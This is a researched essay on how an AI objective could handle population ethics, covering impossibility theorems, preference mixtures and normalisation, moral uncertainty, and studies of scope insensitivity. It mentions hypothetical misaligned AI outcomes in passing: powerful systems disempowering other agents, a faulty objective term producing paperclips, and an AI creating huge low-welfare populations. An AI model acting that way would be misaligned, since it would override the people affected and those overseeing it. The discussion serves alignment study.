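Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking. He has in mind autonomous weapons, software that allocates doctors' time, and open-ended systems that act without their designers' input. He thinks learning the ranking from human feedback would not help, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions, and their pairwise choices will reflect them. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one of the six conclusions while there is so little agreement about which to accept.

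He suggests two alternatives. One is a *partial order*, in which the system may find that neither of two options is better and that they are not equally good. In the simpler theorem, the system has to leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because if it left only one open, the other three would settle it by transitivity.

The other option is to give the system probabilities, so that it might be 70% sure that A+ is better than A. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities must be 25% or more. For a contradiction with n steps, this minimum is 1/n.

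Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems whose objective is certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower other agents, and that those with an uncertain objective will do this only to agents that threaten a wide range of objectives.

His main difficulty is deciding what the system should do when it can't rank its options. It could do nothing, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or ask a human. If it has probabilities for the possible answers, it could act on the most likely one when the margin is large and ask a human otherwise. Asking is sensible if the human has time to think, but it may only hand the conflict to the human. Doing nothing also has consequences. If the AI in world A leaves things as they are because it can't compare A with Z, the ten existing people keep everything and the 990 never live.

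#### Vagueness

The theorems may also be less damaging than they look. The philosopher Teruji Thomas compares arguments of this kind to the ancient puzzle about vague words. In one version, a thousand people stand in a line, each a millimetre shorter than the one before, from 2.5 metres down to 1.5. The first person is clearly tall, and a millimetre can't make the difference between being tall and not, so the last person must be tall too. Nobody accepts this, so we conclude that "tall" is vague.

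There is a similar route from A to a population like Z. We lower everyone's welfare very slightly, add enough people to make up for it, and repeat this until the lives are barely worth living. Each step looks like an improvement. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that "better than" can be vague in the same way as "tall". One of the steps may then not be an improvement, although no particular step definitely fails to be one.

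In *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) gives a simple model in which lives above some level of welfare are very good and lives below the corresponding negative level are very bad. We rank populations by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, and use total welfare only to break ties. If the level is 7, the order of our worlds from best to worst is B, A+, A, E, Z. If it is 8, the order is A+, A, E, Z, B. If it is vague whether the level is 7 or 8, it is unsettled whether B is better than A, but A is definitely better than Z.

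This gap is more useful than the one in the critical-range view, which could not rank A above Z. But the model has a serious drawback, because one life just above the level outweighs any number just below it. If we extend the rule to risky choices in the obvious way, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single very good life also outweighs the certainty of any number of ordinary ones. Thomas uses a similar case against a view of Parfit's, and he doesn't find his own models very promising as theories. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* accepts that Parfit's idea that such comparisons are imprecise might block the argument by slight steps, but concludes that other arguments for the repugnant conclusion are harder to block.

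Another way to avoid Arrhenius's theorems is to deny that a finite number of slight steps can lead from an excellent life to one barely worth living. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology (independently of finite fine-grainedness)* grants that the theorems need this assumption, and that without it a ranking can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions by giving some differences in welfare absolute priority over others. But the assumption is hard to give up. Thomas imagines a century of intense pleasure and shortens the pleasure by a millisecond at a time, replacing it with neutral experience, until after a finite number of steps only a minute of pleasure is left.

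### A mixture for one person

For the reasons described earlier, Armstrong prefers a complete utility function, even if it is complicated. A mixture of rules is also a complete ranking, so the theorem applies to it, but it may avoid the worst cases if each rule has enough influence.

Armstrong illustrates this with somebody who has never thought hard about population ethics. She is vaguely drawn to total utilitarianism and also cares about equality. She remembers many cases from history, novels and films that struck her as good or bad. Armstrong thinks fiction is poor evidence of how the world works but a legitimate source of values. Her one meta-preference is for simple theories.

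After weighting each of these, the AI predicts that she would accept the logic of the mere addition argument but recoil from the repugnant and very repugnant conclusions, because most of the cases she can think of count against them.

The mere addition argument appeals to her preference for simple theories, so that meta-preference adds some weight to the total view. However, the argument doesn't work from an egalitarian starting point, because A+ is less equal than A. Armstrong therefore scales down this extra weight according to how strong her total utilitarianism is compared with her egalitarianism. Suppose she gives the total view and equality a weight of 3 each, her remembered cases 4, and simplicity 2. The total view has half of the combined weight of the first two, so if it gets the same share of the simplicity weight, it gains 1 and rises from 3 to 4.

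The remembered cases also need a formula, and Armstrong expects the best fit to be mainly some form of prioritarianism, with a few complications. For our five worlds, Z's rank depends on which form is used. If it is a sum over people, like the one in the previous section, Z comes first on total welfare and priority and joint first on equality, so it wins with any positive weights, and the result no longer reflects the person's dislike of Z. The smooth minimum M, which averages over people instead of adding, fits her reaction better because it puts Z last.

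We can now score the worlds with b at 1 in M. On each measure, the worst of the five worlds gets 0 and the best gets 1:

| World | Total | Equality | Cases | Score with weights 3, 3, 4 | Score with weights 4, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 1 | 0.91 | 8.04 | 8.51 |
| A+ | 0.68 | 0 | 0.42 | 3.71 | 4.39 |
| B | 0.74 | 1 | 0.68 | 7.91 | 8.65 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

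The two compromise worlds, A and B, rank highest, as Armstrong expects of the mixture. It allows a mild increase in inequality in return for a large gain in total welfare or for the worst off, but it mainly rules out worlds that do extremely well on one measure by severely sacrificing the others.

The extra weight from the mere addition argument changes the system's choice from A to B. Armstrong admits that he could have tested the argument against the person's preferences as a whole, and that it would then have failed and added no weight. He counted it because it sounds persuasive even to people who ought to reject it, which seems a weak reason to change the size of a population. He also picked the arguments himself, because philosophers find them important. The order in which the person meets them can affect the result.

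Her remembered cases may rest on factual errors too. She may have formed her egalitarian feelings by imagining herself poor, and poor people might suffer more or less than she imagines. Correcting that belief may change how much she cares about equality, so the AI cannot always correct her factual beliefs without changing her values.

Armstrong would still rather give a preference a low weight than delete it, because keeping an unimportant one at a low weight does little harm and he distrusts very simple objectives.

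### Putting the rules on one scale

The scores above depended on how we scaled the measures. Armstrong explores scaling in a model that leaves population size fixed, so that readers' opinions about population ethics don't get in the way. A hundred people live in a world where n of them smile. Someone thinks that more smiling is always better, but also finds it creepy when almost everyone smiles. Armstrong represents the two preferences as

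U₁(n) = 2n − 100

U₂(n) = 2 × min(94 − n, 0).

U₁ rises with every smile. U₂ is 0 up to 94 smiles and then falls by 2 for each additional one.

He first applies mean-max normalisation, which sets each preference's average at 0 and its best value at 1. U₁ has an average of 0 and a best value of 100, so he divides it by 100. U₂ is at its best value, 0, in 95 of the 101 possible worlds, and its average is −42/101, or about −0.42. He therefore divides it by about 0.42, which magnifies it. After scaling, each extra smile adds 0.02 to the first preference, and each smile beyond 94 subtracts about 4.8 from the second.

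With equal weights, the sum creeps upwards until 94 people are smiling and then drops steeply, so 94 is the best number. In fact, the second preference needs very little weight to have this effect. If the first has a weight of 1, the break-even weight for the second is

w₂ = (1/50) ÷ (101/21) = 21/5050 ≈ 0.004.

Above that, 94 smiles is best. Below it, 100 is best. At exactly that weight, every number from 94 to 100 is equally good.

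If both preferences are reversed, smiles are bad but nearly universal smiling is good. The second preference now rates most worlds equally and only the few with nearly universal smiling higher. Its best world is far above its average, so the scaling shrinks its values. With equal weights, the best number of smiles is 0. When the second preference's weight passes 585/303 (about 1.93), the best number jumps to 100, so no choice of weights makes a number in between the best.

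Armstrong likes that mean-max gives great influence to a preference that excludes only a few worlds, which leaves plenty of room for other preferences, and much less to one that excludes all but a few. He suggests that the first preference could stand for total utilitarianism and the second for averaging, or for a dislike of worlds where everybody has very low welfare.

The alternative is *min-max normalisation*, which gives the worst outcome 0 and the best 1, as in the table above. Armstrong assumes this method in his population example, though he concedes that it has no particularly attractive formal properties. In the smiles model, it raises the break-even weight for the creepy feeling from 0.004 to 0.06 and lowers the break-even weight in the reversed case from 1.93 to 1. It therefore gives less protection to someone who only wants to avoid a few outcomes.

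The same difference appears in our five worlds. Suppose a system combines the total view with a rule that ranks Z last and the other four worlds equally. To make the system choose B instead of Z, the second rule needs about an eighth of the total view's weight under mean-max and about a quarter under min-max.

#### Whose best and worst?

Armstrong scales each utility function u so that its expected value is 1 under the policy that is best for u and 0 under the policy that is worst for u. This assumes that everyone else behaves as they would have anyway. Armstrong compares policies because real cases don't come with a short list of possible worlds.

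Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked Armstrong how capable the person following these policies is supposed to be. Suppose one utility function is total pleasure. An ideal maximiser could take over the universe and fill it with pleasure or with pain. An ordinary human might control an eight-billionth of the universe, so the gap between the best and worst outcomes would be eight billion times smaller. For a second utility function with strongly diminishing returns, the gap for an ideal maximiser might be only twice the gap for a human. Normalisation divides each utility function by its gap, so moving from the human standard to the ideal one reduces the influence of total pleasure on any choice by a factor of four billion relative to the second function.

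Armstrong first answered that either standard would work, then corrected himself and chose the human one, based on the best and worst that this particular person could do. Dai objected that an AI would then extract different values from two people who differed only in ability. Armstrong replied that the scale is meant to measure how much a utility function gains when this person switches from opposing it to promoting it. If she is about to program a powerful AI, the gain is huge, and he would include all of it. This makes the definition clear, but the result is still odd, because somebody's concern for equality should not depend on her job.

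The weights also depend on when the utility functions are scaled. One utility function may depend mostly on what happens tomorrow, and another on whether the person does the same thing every day for ten years. Scaling them in two days' time would give very different weights from scaling them today. Armstrong would therefore scale them once and never repeat it. Dai thought that if we are almost certain to regret the weights later, something must be wrong with the method. Armstrong considers this unavoidable for any method based on differences in expected future value. One alternative is to turn each utility function into examples and measure how strongly the person reacts to them, but he thinks that would leave scope insensitivity in place.

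Dai would rather keep our options open until we understand our values better, and use a synthesis only if competition or lack of time forces us to. Armstrong doubts that there are true values to find. He thinks some sets of moral principles may be almost objectively better than others, but that there is no complete ranking of them and no best one. This partial ranking of moral theories is close to the partial order that Eckersley recommends for outcomes, though Armstrong still wants the AI to have a complete utility function.

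#### One bad term

Another commenter rejected Armstrong's assumption that complexity makes an objective safer. Suppose an AI adds up 1,000 weak preferences, each meant to stay small, but a mistake in defining one of them lets that preference's value reach a million in a world full of paperclips. The AI will make paperclips, however sensible the other 999 are.

The sum can fail without a mistake of this kind. If every term rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it, the AI gets the highest score by devoting everything to whichever term rises most per unit of resources. Adding terms that need few resources to satisfy doesn't prevent this. A slight wish to preserve beetles might get us a few beetles in a small box, with over 99.99% of resources still going to paperclips. The commenter expected the same result if everyone able to program wrote down a bounded utility function and we added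 them up.

Armstrong agreed, and suggested that a smooth minimum would be better than a sum here. He maintained that throwing preferences away is a bad idea, and that keeping them is necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome.

Min-max scaling could also limit the faulty term to 1 by dividing it by its true range. But that range has to include the world full of paperclips. If the range is set by the best and worst outcomes an ordinary person could bring about, as Armstrong proposes, it may leave that world out.

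### Why the total view takes over

Another way to combine rules is to treat them as rival theories, one of which may be true. To find an option's *expected moral value*, we multiply the option's value under each theory by our credence in that theory (how probable we think it is) and add up the results. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, prefer this to following the most probable theory. Someone who followed the most probable theory when she had only 10% credence in it could choose an option that she is 90% sure is much worse. Greaves and Ord add that the same approach could apply to a group whose members disagree, with people in place of theories.

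As populations grow, expected moral value provably comes to agree with the total view, even for someone who thinks the total view is very probably false. This happens because the stakes keep growing with population size on the total view but stay bounded on most rival theories.

We can see this in a choice between A and a version of Z with more people. Suppose we divide our credence between the total and average views, and count a point of total welfare as much as a point of average welfare. On the average view, A is better by 9.8 however large Z is, while on the total view each additional person in Z adds 0.2 to Z's value.

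| Credence in the total view | Population at which Z overtakes A |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 550 |
| 1% | about 5,350 |
| 0.1% | about 49,450 |
| one in a million | about 49 million |

Counting a point of average welfare as a million points of total welfare would raise these thresholds enormously, but it would not remove them.

Greaves and Ord find the same pattern when we add a single person whose welfare is positive but below average. The gain in total welfare is the same whatever the size of the existing population, while the fall in the average shrinks as that population grows. If we have 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, adding somebody at 4 to a population at 10 counts as an improvement once that population has at least 148 members. Someone who is uncertain between the two views therefore ends up following the average view in small populations and the total view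 in large ones, which is the opposite of what variable-value views were designed to do.

The numbers are more striking when the rival theory counts only people who already exist. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and that the present generation can reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. On the total view, the expected benefit is a tenth of one generation's welfare and the sacrifice is a thousandth, so the net gain is 99 times the loss on the rival theory. A credence of just over 1% in the total view is therefore enough to justify the sacrifice.

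The ratio is a hundred million to one for settling 100,000 planets. This assumes that each settlement lasts 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life, and that people today give up 10% of their quality of life for a century.

If we apply the method to people who disagree, a small minority could have the same power. In the extinction case, an AI that gave every person an equal share of the credence would follow the 2% who held the total view, even if the other 98% cared only about people now alive.

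#### Critical levels and extreme cases

Critical-level views also place no limit on the value of large populations, so the total view can't simply outweigh them. Greaves and Ord show that credence in several such views has the same effect as credence in a single view at their average critical level, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the total view, whose critical level is 0, and 10% in a view with a critical level of 3 have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 0.6. The people of Z have welfare below 0.6, so making Z larger would make it worse. But a large enough population with welfare of 0.7 would still rank above any population of excellent lives.

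Somebody who finds this unacceptable may want to reject expected moral value. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy, because a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not determine what we do, whatever the supposed stakes. They also compare the repugnant case to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger claims to have secret powers and offers any finite reward you name in return for your wallet. If you maximise expected value and have any credence in his story, you seem obliged to hand it over, provided you name a big enough reward.

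They think the extinction and settlement cases are more like buying insurance. They also think nobody who has followed the debate should give the total view a probability much below 1%, and that most people already believe extinction would be very bad. This distinction is fair for a human adviser but less helpful for an AI that can create beings easily, since it might face something close to the extreme case.

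Eckersley points out that large enough populations still lead to the repugnant conclusion if the objective includes total welfare in any form that can rise without limit, such as its logarithm. He makes the same objection to fixed exchange rates between total and average welfare, which may look reasonable at today's population but become meaningless if technology allows a much larger one.

### What rescaling can prevent

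The total view dominates the combined objective only if the exchange rate between theories stays fixed as populations grow. Greaves and Ord describe two main ways to set this rate. A *content-based* method sets it using something the theories agree about. For example, the total view and the view that only existing people matter can agree on the value of curing an existing person's illness, so we can give that cure the same value under both. The figures for extinction and settlement use this method, which allows the total view to dominate.

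A *structural* method ignores what the theories are about and gives each one the same spread of values across the options. Min-max is the best-known example. Others equalise the variance, which also works for some theories with no best or worst outcome. Greaves and Ord find that the total view dominates much less easily under structural methods, though it still can under some.

If the system scales each theory over only the options it currently faces, the total view can never count for more than its credence. When the only options are A and Z, A scores 1 and Z scores 0 on the average view, and the scores are reversed on the total view. With 1% credence in the total view, the system chooses A, even if Z contains trillions of people. But this scaling ignores the stakes, so at equal credence, a theory on which two options barely differ counts as much as one on which the wrong choice would be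 a catastrophe.

The choice can also depend on options that nobody picks. Suppose the credences are 45% in the total view and 55% in the average view, and the system rescales whenever its options change:

| Options | Score of A | Score of B | Score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| A, B and Z with 1,000 people | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| A, B and Z with a million people | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

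The system first chooses A. When Z becomes available, it switches to B, and when Z gets bigger, it switches back to A. Z is never chosen, and it changes the result only because it stretches the total view's scale, which makes the difference between A and B look smaller.

Scaling over all possible options would stop this switching, but it is hard to say which options count as possible. If they include astronomically large populations, the total view will have almost no influence on ordinary decisions.

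We have the same choice with Armstrong's mixture. Suppose we scale the five worlds once, with weights of 4, 3 and 4, and the AI later discovers that it can create a million people with a welfare of 0.2 each. This new world scores about 1,058 on total welfare, where the old maximum was 1. Its overall score is about 4,236, compared with 8.65 for B, so the AI creates the million people. If we rescale instead, A and B lose nearly all their credit for total welfare and fall to 6.63 and 5.71. The new world, with a million people whose lives are barely worth living, then ties for best with E, which has one very happy person, at a score of 7.

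## How people's valuations respond to numbers

Armstrong expected that weighting preferences by how strongly people react to examples would preserve scope insensitivity, which is people's weak response to large numbers. Any system that learns its objective from people's reactions has the same problem. If people feel nearly the same about a thousand deaths as about a million, they will rate the two nearly the same. Most of the evidence for scope insensitivity comes from economists pricing environmental damage and psychologists studying how people value lives.

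### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known study followed the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska, after which Exxon faced claims for damage to places and animals that most people would never see. Economists estimate such losses by *contingent valuation*, a survey in which people state how much they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon paid a team of economists to test whether these surveys are accurate.

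The team recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta. They read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that wire nets over the ponds would prevent this but would make oil products more expensive. They then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Nobody saw more than one of these numbers. The team kept 855 of the answers for its analysis:

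| Birds saved per year | Answers | Mean payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

If people had valued every bird equally, $80 for 2,000 birds would have meant $8,000 for 200,000. The answers ranged from nothing to $1,550, so the means are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true difference between the first and third groups could be from −$21 to +$37. That range is consistent with a small increase but not with a nearly proportional one.

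The design has a weakness, though, because respondents also read what share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl died in the ponds. Depending on the version, this was "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Anyone who went by these shares would have seen little difference between the first two versions.

The team avoided this problem in its second experiment. It asked 1,607 people about response centres that would limit the damage either from small oil spills only or from all spills. The plan for all spills included everything in the smaller plan, but people would not pay more for it. When they named their own figure, the average was higher for small spills alone.

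*Scope Insensitivity*, a blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, collects similar results. Toronto residents would pay little more to clean up all the polluted lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. When people in four western US states put a price on protecting local wilderness, they offered just 28% more for all 57 areas than for a single one.

### Cancer risk in drinking water

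The post also reports that when the risk from chlorinated drinking water rose by a factor of 600, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. The payments are correct, but the risks do not match the original study. Carson and Mitchell's table in *Public Preferences Towards Environmental Risks* (2000) lists reductions of 0.04 and 2.43 deaths per 100,000 people, which differ by a factor of about 61. Carson and Mitchell also reject the conclusion that people ignored the numbers.

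Their survey took place in Herrin, an Illinois town of about 10,000 people. Chlorine kills germs in water but also creates chemicals that slightly raise the risk of cancer 20 to 30 years later. Interviewers completed 237 interviews in people's homes, each lasting about half an hour. They explained the risks with a chart that showed other causes of death, and translated each risk into cigarettes. For example, they compared a reduction of 2.43 per 100,000 to cutting a lifetime's smoking from 65 cigarettes to 11.

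Each person valued three reductions. One half of the sample got three small ones and the other half three larger ones:

| Group | Fewer deaths a year per 100,000 | Mean payment a year | Share who would pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reductions | 0.04 | $3.78 | 87% |
| Small reductions | 0.43 | $11.37 | 66% |
| Small reductions | 1.33 | $23.73 | 42% |
| Larger reductions | 2.43 | $15.23 | 58% |
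| Larger reductions | 4.43 | $26.25 | 39% |
| Larger reductions | 8.93 | $44.27 | 20% |

The payments rise with the size of the reduction, and the differences between the two groups are statistically significant, but the payments rise less than proportionally. After leaving out extreme answers and allowing for each reduction's place in its set of three, Carson and Mitchell find that payment grows roughly as the reduction to the power 0.54, so a reduction ten times as large is worth about 3.5 times as much.

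As a result, a life is valued more highly when the reduction in risk is spread over more people. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people saves one life on average. On the same fitted curve, the people of Herrin valued a life saved this way at about $1.7 million for the smallest reduction and $137,000 for the largest. Yet most of them would have paid nothing for the smallest reduction. Adding up what people would pay therefore makes very small reductions look like good value per life saved, even though a majority would vote against them.

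### The same lives in a larger crowd

Psychologists have found that people put less value on saving a fixed number of lives when more lives are at risk overall. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) calls this *psychophysical numbing* and reports it in its first two studies. For example, a programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees seemed more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000, where it would save 41% of the people, than in a camp of 250,000, where it would save about 2%.

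In a third study, reported in *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024), people stated how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk. That is $1,111 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

Both the number of lives and the share seem to have had some influence on people's answers. People would have asked for 9,000 both times if only the number had mattered to them, and would have gone from 9,000 to 174,000 if only the share had. The actual answer lies between 9,000 and 174,000.

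The grant study may exaggerate the effect on the value of a life. People could reasonably expect a good treatment for a common disease to save more lives than a good treatment for a rare one, and so regard saving 9,000 out of 290,000 as a poor use of $10 million. They would then be judging the institute's performance rather than the value of a life. This explanation fits the refugee camps less well, because the programme saved 4,500 people in each camp.

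### Why the numbers have so little effect

One explanation for the bird study is that people judge by a single imagined case. They picture an exhausted bird soaked in oil, and how upset they feel determines what they would pay. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015), a review that shares its title with Yudkowsky's post, describes evidence that such images drive giving. People feel more sympathy for victims who are easy to see or imagine. In one brain-imaging study, an area linked to reward was more active when people saw identified victims, and this activity predicted how much they would donate. But these findings do not establish that the image alone sets the amount and that the number of victims has no effect.

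Another possibility is that people are buying moral satisfaction. They pay until they feel they have done their duty, and the amount depends on their character and income, not on the number of birds. This also predicts flat payments, so the bird study is consistent with both explanations. A comment under Yudkowsky's post suggests asking people how to spend a fixed sum that must go to charity, so that they can't buy extra satisfaction by paying more. The grant study came close to this, because the $10 million was not the respondents' own money, and their answers still depended on how many people were at risk. Satisfaction from paying is therefore unlikely to explain numbing, though it may well explain part of the bird results.

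Another possible explanation for the bird results is that some respondents estimated what the policy would cost instead of what it was worth to them. The team found in early trials that respondents often tried to do this. Someone estimating the cost of wire nets has no reason to give a higher figure when the nets save more birds. The final questionnaire reminded respondents in bold type that the value of the birds was what mattered, but some may have gone on estimating costs.

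Slovic explains numbing by comparing feelings with the senses. We can hear a whisper in a quiet room but not in a noisy one. Similarly, the first life at risk produces a strong feeling, and each further life adds less. He suggests that we would probably feel no different about saving 88 people than about saving 87. On this account, people's sensitivity to numbers diminishes but doesn't disappear, which fits the water study better than the bird study.

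The psychologist Christopher Olivola, in an article for the British Academy, traces people's diminishing sensitivity to death tolls back to the events they hear about. Most deadly events kill very few people, so if we judge a toll by comparing it with others we know of, differences between small tolls will seem larger than equal differences between large ones.

Suppose someone remembers 100 disasters, of which 60 killed fewer than 10 people, 30 killed between 10 and 100, and 9 killed between 100 and 1,000. A rise from 10 deaths to 100 moves a disaster past 30 others, while a rise from 100 to 1,000 moves it past only 9. The theory predicts that sensitivity to the number of deaths differs between countries, because people in a country that rarely has mass deaths have a different set of events to compare with. This prediction makes the theory easier to test than the analogy with hearing.

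The share of people saved may also affect valuations separately from the number saved, because shares are easier to judge. A programme that saves 80% of the people at risk is obviously good, but it is hard to know whether saving 80 people is good without something to compare it with. Dickert and colleagues add that people want to feel their help makes a difference. Hearing about victims who can't be helped weakens that feeling and can make people less willing to help the victims they could save.

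#### When compassion falls

In some experiments, people give less as the number of victims grows. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes this from compassion that merely levels off. In an Israeli study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people saw a photograph of either eight children who needed $300,000 for cancer treatment or just one of those children, who needed the same amount. They donated much more to single children than to the group.

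The number of people may not fully explain this result, because a portrait also makes one child stand out more than a group photograph does, and identified individuals attract more sympathy anyway. Slovic and his collaborators have since found that compassion can begin to fall with as few as two victims, which difficulty in imagining large numbers can't explain. Slovic thinks people feel less when their attention is divided between two people than when it is on one.

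Aid after real disasters follows similar patterns but is harder to interpret. In 2010, an earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in aid, while floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. Haiti received roughly nine times as much per affected person. Dickert and colleagues warn against treating aid as a direct measure of how much donors value lives, since the cost of helping someone may differ between countries.

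### Seeing the numbers side by side

Nobody in the bird study could compare 2,000 birds with 200,000. When people see several quantities together, they usually respond to them more.

The water survey allows a direct check, because each person saw all three reductions in a set before valuing any of them. We can compare payments within a group, where the same people judged different reductions, and between groups, where different people judged them. A convenient measure is how much payment rises when the reduction becomes ten times as large, calculated from the means in the table:

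| Comparison | Increase in payment for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|
| Between groups, smallest with smallest | 2.2 times |
| Between groups, middle with middle | 2.3 times |
| Between groups, largest with largest | 2.1 times |
| Within the group with small reductions | 3.3 times |
| Within the group with larger reductions | 6.6 times |

The same survey thus gives a much steeper response when one person makes the comparison. It also produced a reversal, in which people would pay $23.73 for a reduction of 1.33 when it was the largest of three, but only $15.23 for a reduction of 2.43 when it was the smallest. Carson and Mitchell interpret this as strategic answering. Only one filter system would be built, so people may have overstated the value of the one they wanted and understated the others. We would equally expect this pattern if people partly judged each reduction by its rank among the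 three, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

Other methods use the same effect. In a *choice experiment*, people choose between options that differ in quantity and price, so they see the quantities together. The economists Foster and Mourato found that answers were more sensitive to scope this way than in a parallel contingent-valuation survey. However, there is evidence that choice experiments overstate the total people would really pay by more than contingent valuation does. Christopher Hsee and colleagues have proposed asking people to value one life first and then many. People who have named a figure for one person tend to raise their figure for the group because they want to be consistent.

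Comparing options doesn't always lead people to scale their valuations in proportion to the numbers. Dickert and colleagues asked 41 people at the University of Vienna to imagine distributing up to €5,000 in a village short of food. Participants chose among three graphs. As the number of people in need grew, spending rose proportionally in one, rose more and more slowly in another, and fell in the third. Nobody chose the falling graph. Judging by the reported test statistics, about three-quarters chose the proportional graph and the rest chose the slowing one.

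The same participants then chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and feeding 105 of 247. About two-thirds of those who answered chose the first project, which saved three fewer people, even though they could see both numbers. This is weak evidence about how much people value lives, because the sample was so small and the options differed by only three lives. But it shows that someone can endorse a proportional rule and depart from it a few minutes later.

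Telling people about their inconsistency may not help either. In one experiment, researchers explained to donors that people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. The donors then gave less to the identified victim and no more to statistical ones.

### How large should the response be?

In 1993, an expert panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration responded to results like those of the bird study by recommending a *scope test*. In this test, researchers ask separate groups about different amounts of damage and check that the answers rise with the amount. Economists have argued since then about how often surveys pass and how much passing proves.

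Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, argue that critics had grouped together several different effects, only some of which conflict with economic theory. They report their own test, in which people did respond to scope, and argue that poor survey design can make people look insensitive when they are not. The finding about Ontario's lakes, for instance, came from a short telephone survey that gave very little detail about the clean-up. Their later paper suggests that when people value health risks, most failures to respond to scope occur in surveys with brief explanations and no visual aids.

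Better survey design can make people's valuations much more sensitive to numbers. The same paper describes an experiment in which Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham compared three ways of presenting a risk. Payment barely depended on the size of the risk reduction with the first, depended on it somewhat with the second, and rose almost in proportion to it with the third. Evidently, the people in that experiment used the numbers once they understood them. Poor design is a less convincing explanation for the results of the bird study, because its team tested the questionnaire in focus groups, interviews and large trials.

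A survey can pass the scope test with a very small increase in stated value, and for birds, economic theory doesn't say exactly how large the increase should be. Someone who cares mainly that the species survives may see little added value in saving another 198,000 out of 8.5 million birds. Budgets also limit the increase, because few people could pay $8,000 a year for nets. Another comment under Yudkowsky's post points out that people may offer what they consider a fair share of a joint effort, which need not rise in proportion to the number of animals. None of this explains why the average stayed near $80, since many households could have paid a little more for a hundred times as many birds.

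Expected utility theory sets a stricter standard for small risks to one's own life. Carson and Mitchell note that, under this theory, people should pay almost in proportion to the reduction in risk, as long as the sums are small compared with income. Their own results pass the scope test but fall well short of proportionality, especially for the smallest risks. Whether such a shortfall is a mistake is a separate question, and the answer may differ for birds, strangers and oneself.

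### Three different patterns

People use "scope insensitivity" for at least three patterns, which would have very different effects on a system that learned from them. In the table, one life has a value of 1 under every pattern, and N is the number of lives saved:

| Pattern | Formula | 1 life | 10 lives | 100 lives | 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, for comparison | N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
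| No response | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₁₀N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Falling | N^(−0.1) | 1 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

In the bird study, payments barely changed with the number of birds. If they had grown as slowly as the differences between groups in the water survey, the average would have risen from $80 to about $380. A system that learned its values from the bird answers would assign almost the same value to saving 2,000 birds as to saving 200,000.

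A logarithmic response still favours saving more lives, but every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Yudkowsky describes this as the usual finding. Dickert and colleagues instead model numbing as N^b, with b between 0 and 1. The water survey fits this formula better. Payment rose by $7.59 when the reduction went from 0.04 to 0.43, and by $14.88 when it went from 0.43 to 4.43, whereas a logarithmic response would have added about the same amount each time.

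The falling pattern is the only one in which saving more people is worth less. It describes how much people feel and give, which is not enough to infer that donors would rather save one child than eight. The Vienna participants all rejected the pattern when they saw it drawn as a graph. A system trained on donation records would not have their answers to correct that inference.

The choice of formula matters most when a system has to extrapolate. With b = 0.34, which matches the differences between groups in the water survey, the power formula gives 10.5 for a thousand lives and the logarithm gives 4. For a billion lives, the power formula gives about 1,150 and the logarithm gives 10. The number of birds varied by a factor of 100 and the cancer risks by a factor of 223, so a designer can't determine from either study which curve to use for a billion lives.

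## Is insensitivity to numbers an error or a preference?

Before choosing a curve for a billion lives, a designer has to decide whether the AI should copy people's weak response to numbers. Yudkowsky and Slovic regard this response as an error, which suggests that an AI should correct it. Several online critics of Yudkowsky's post think the weak response can be a real preference, which an AI should then respect. In Armstrong's synthesis, the answer depends on each person's meta-preferences, which determine how much weight her own reactions get.

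### The case for calling it an error

Someone who drowns in a flood loses just as much whether she drowns alone or with a thousand others, even though the number of victims changes how we feel about her. If saving her is worth a great deal when she is the only person in danger, it is hard to see why it should be worth a thousandth of that when she is one of many. One commenter imagines a man who admits to torturing an animal in his apartment. Nobody would excuse him because people are torturing about ten billion other animals.

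This argument relies on there being someone with a life to lose, so it may not carry over to beings who don't exist yet.

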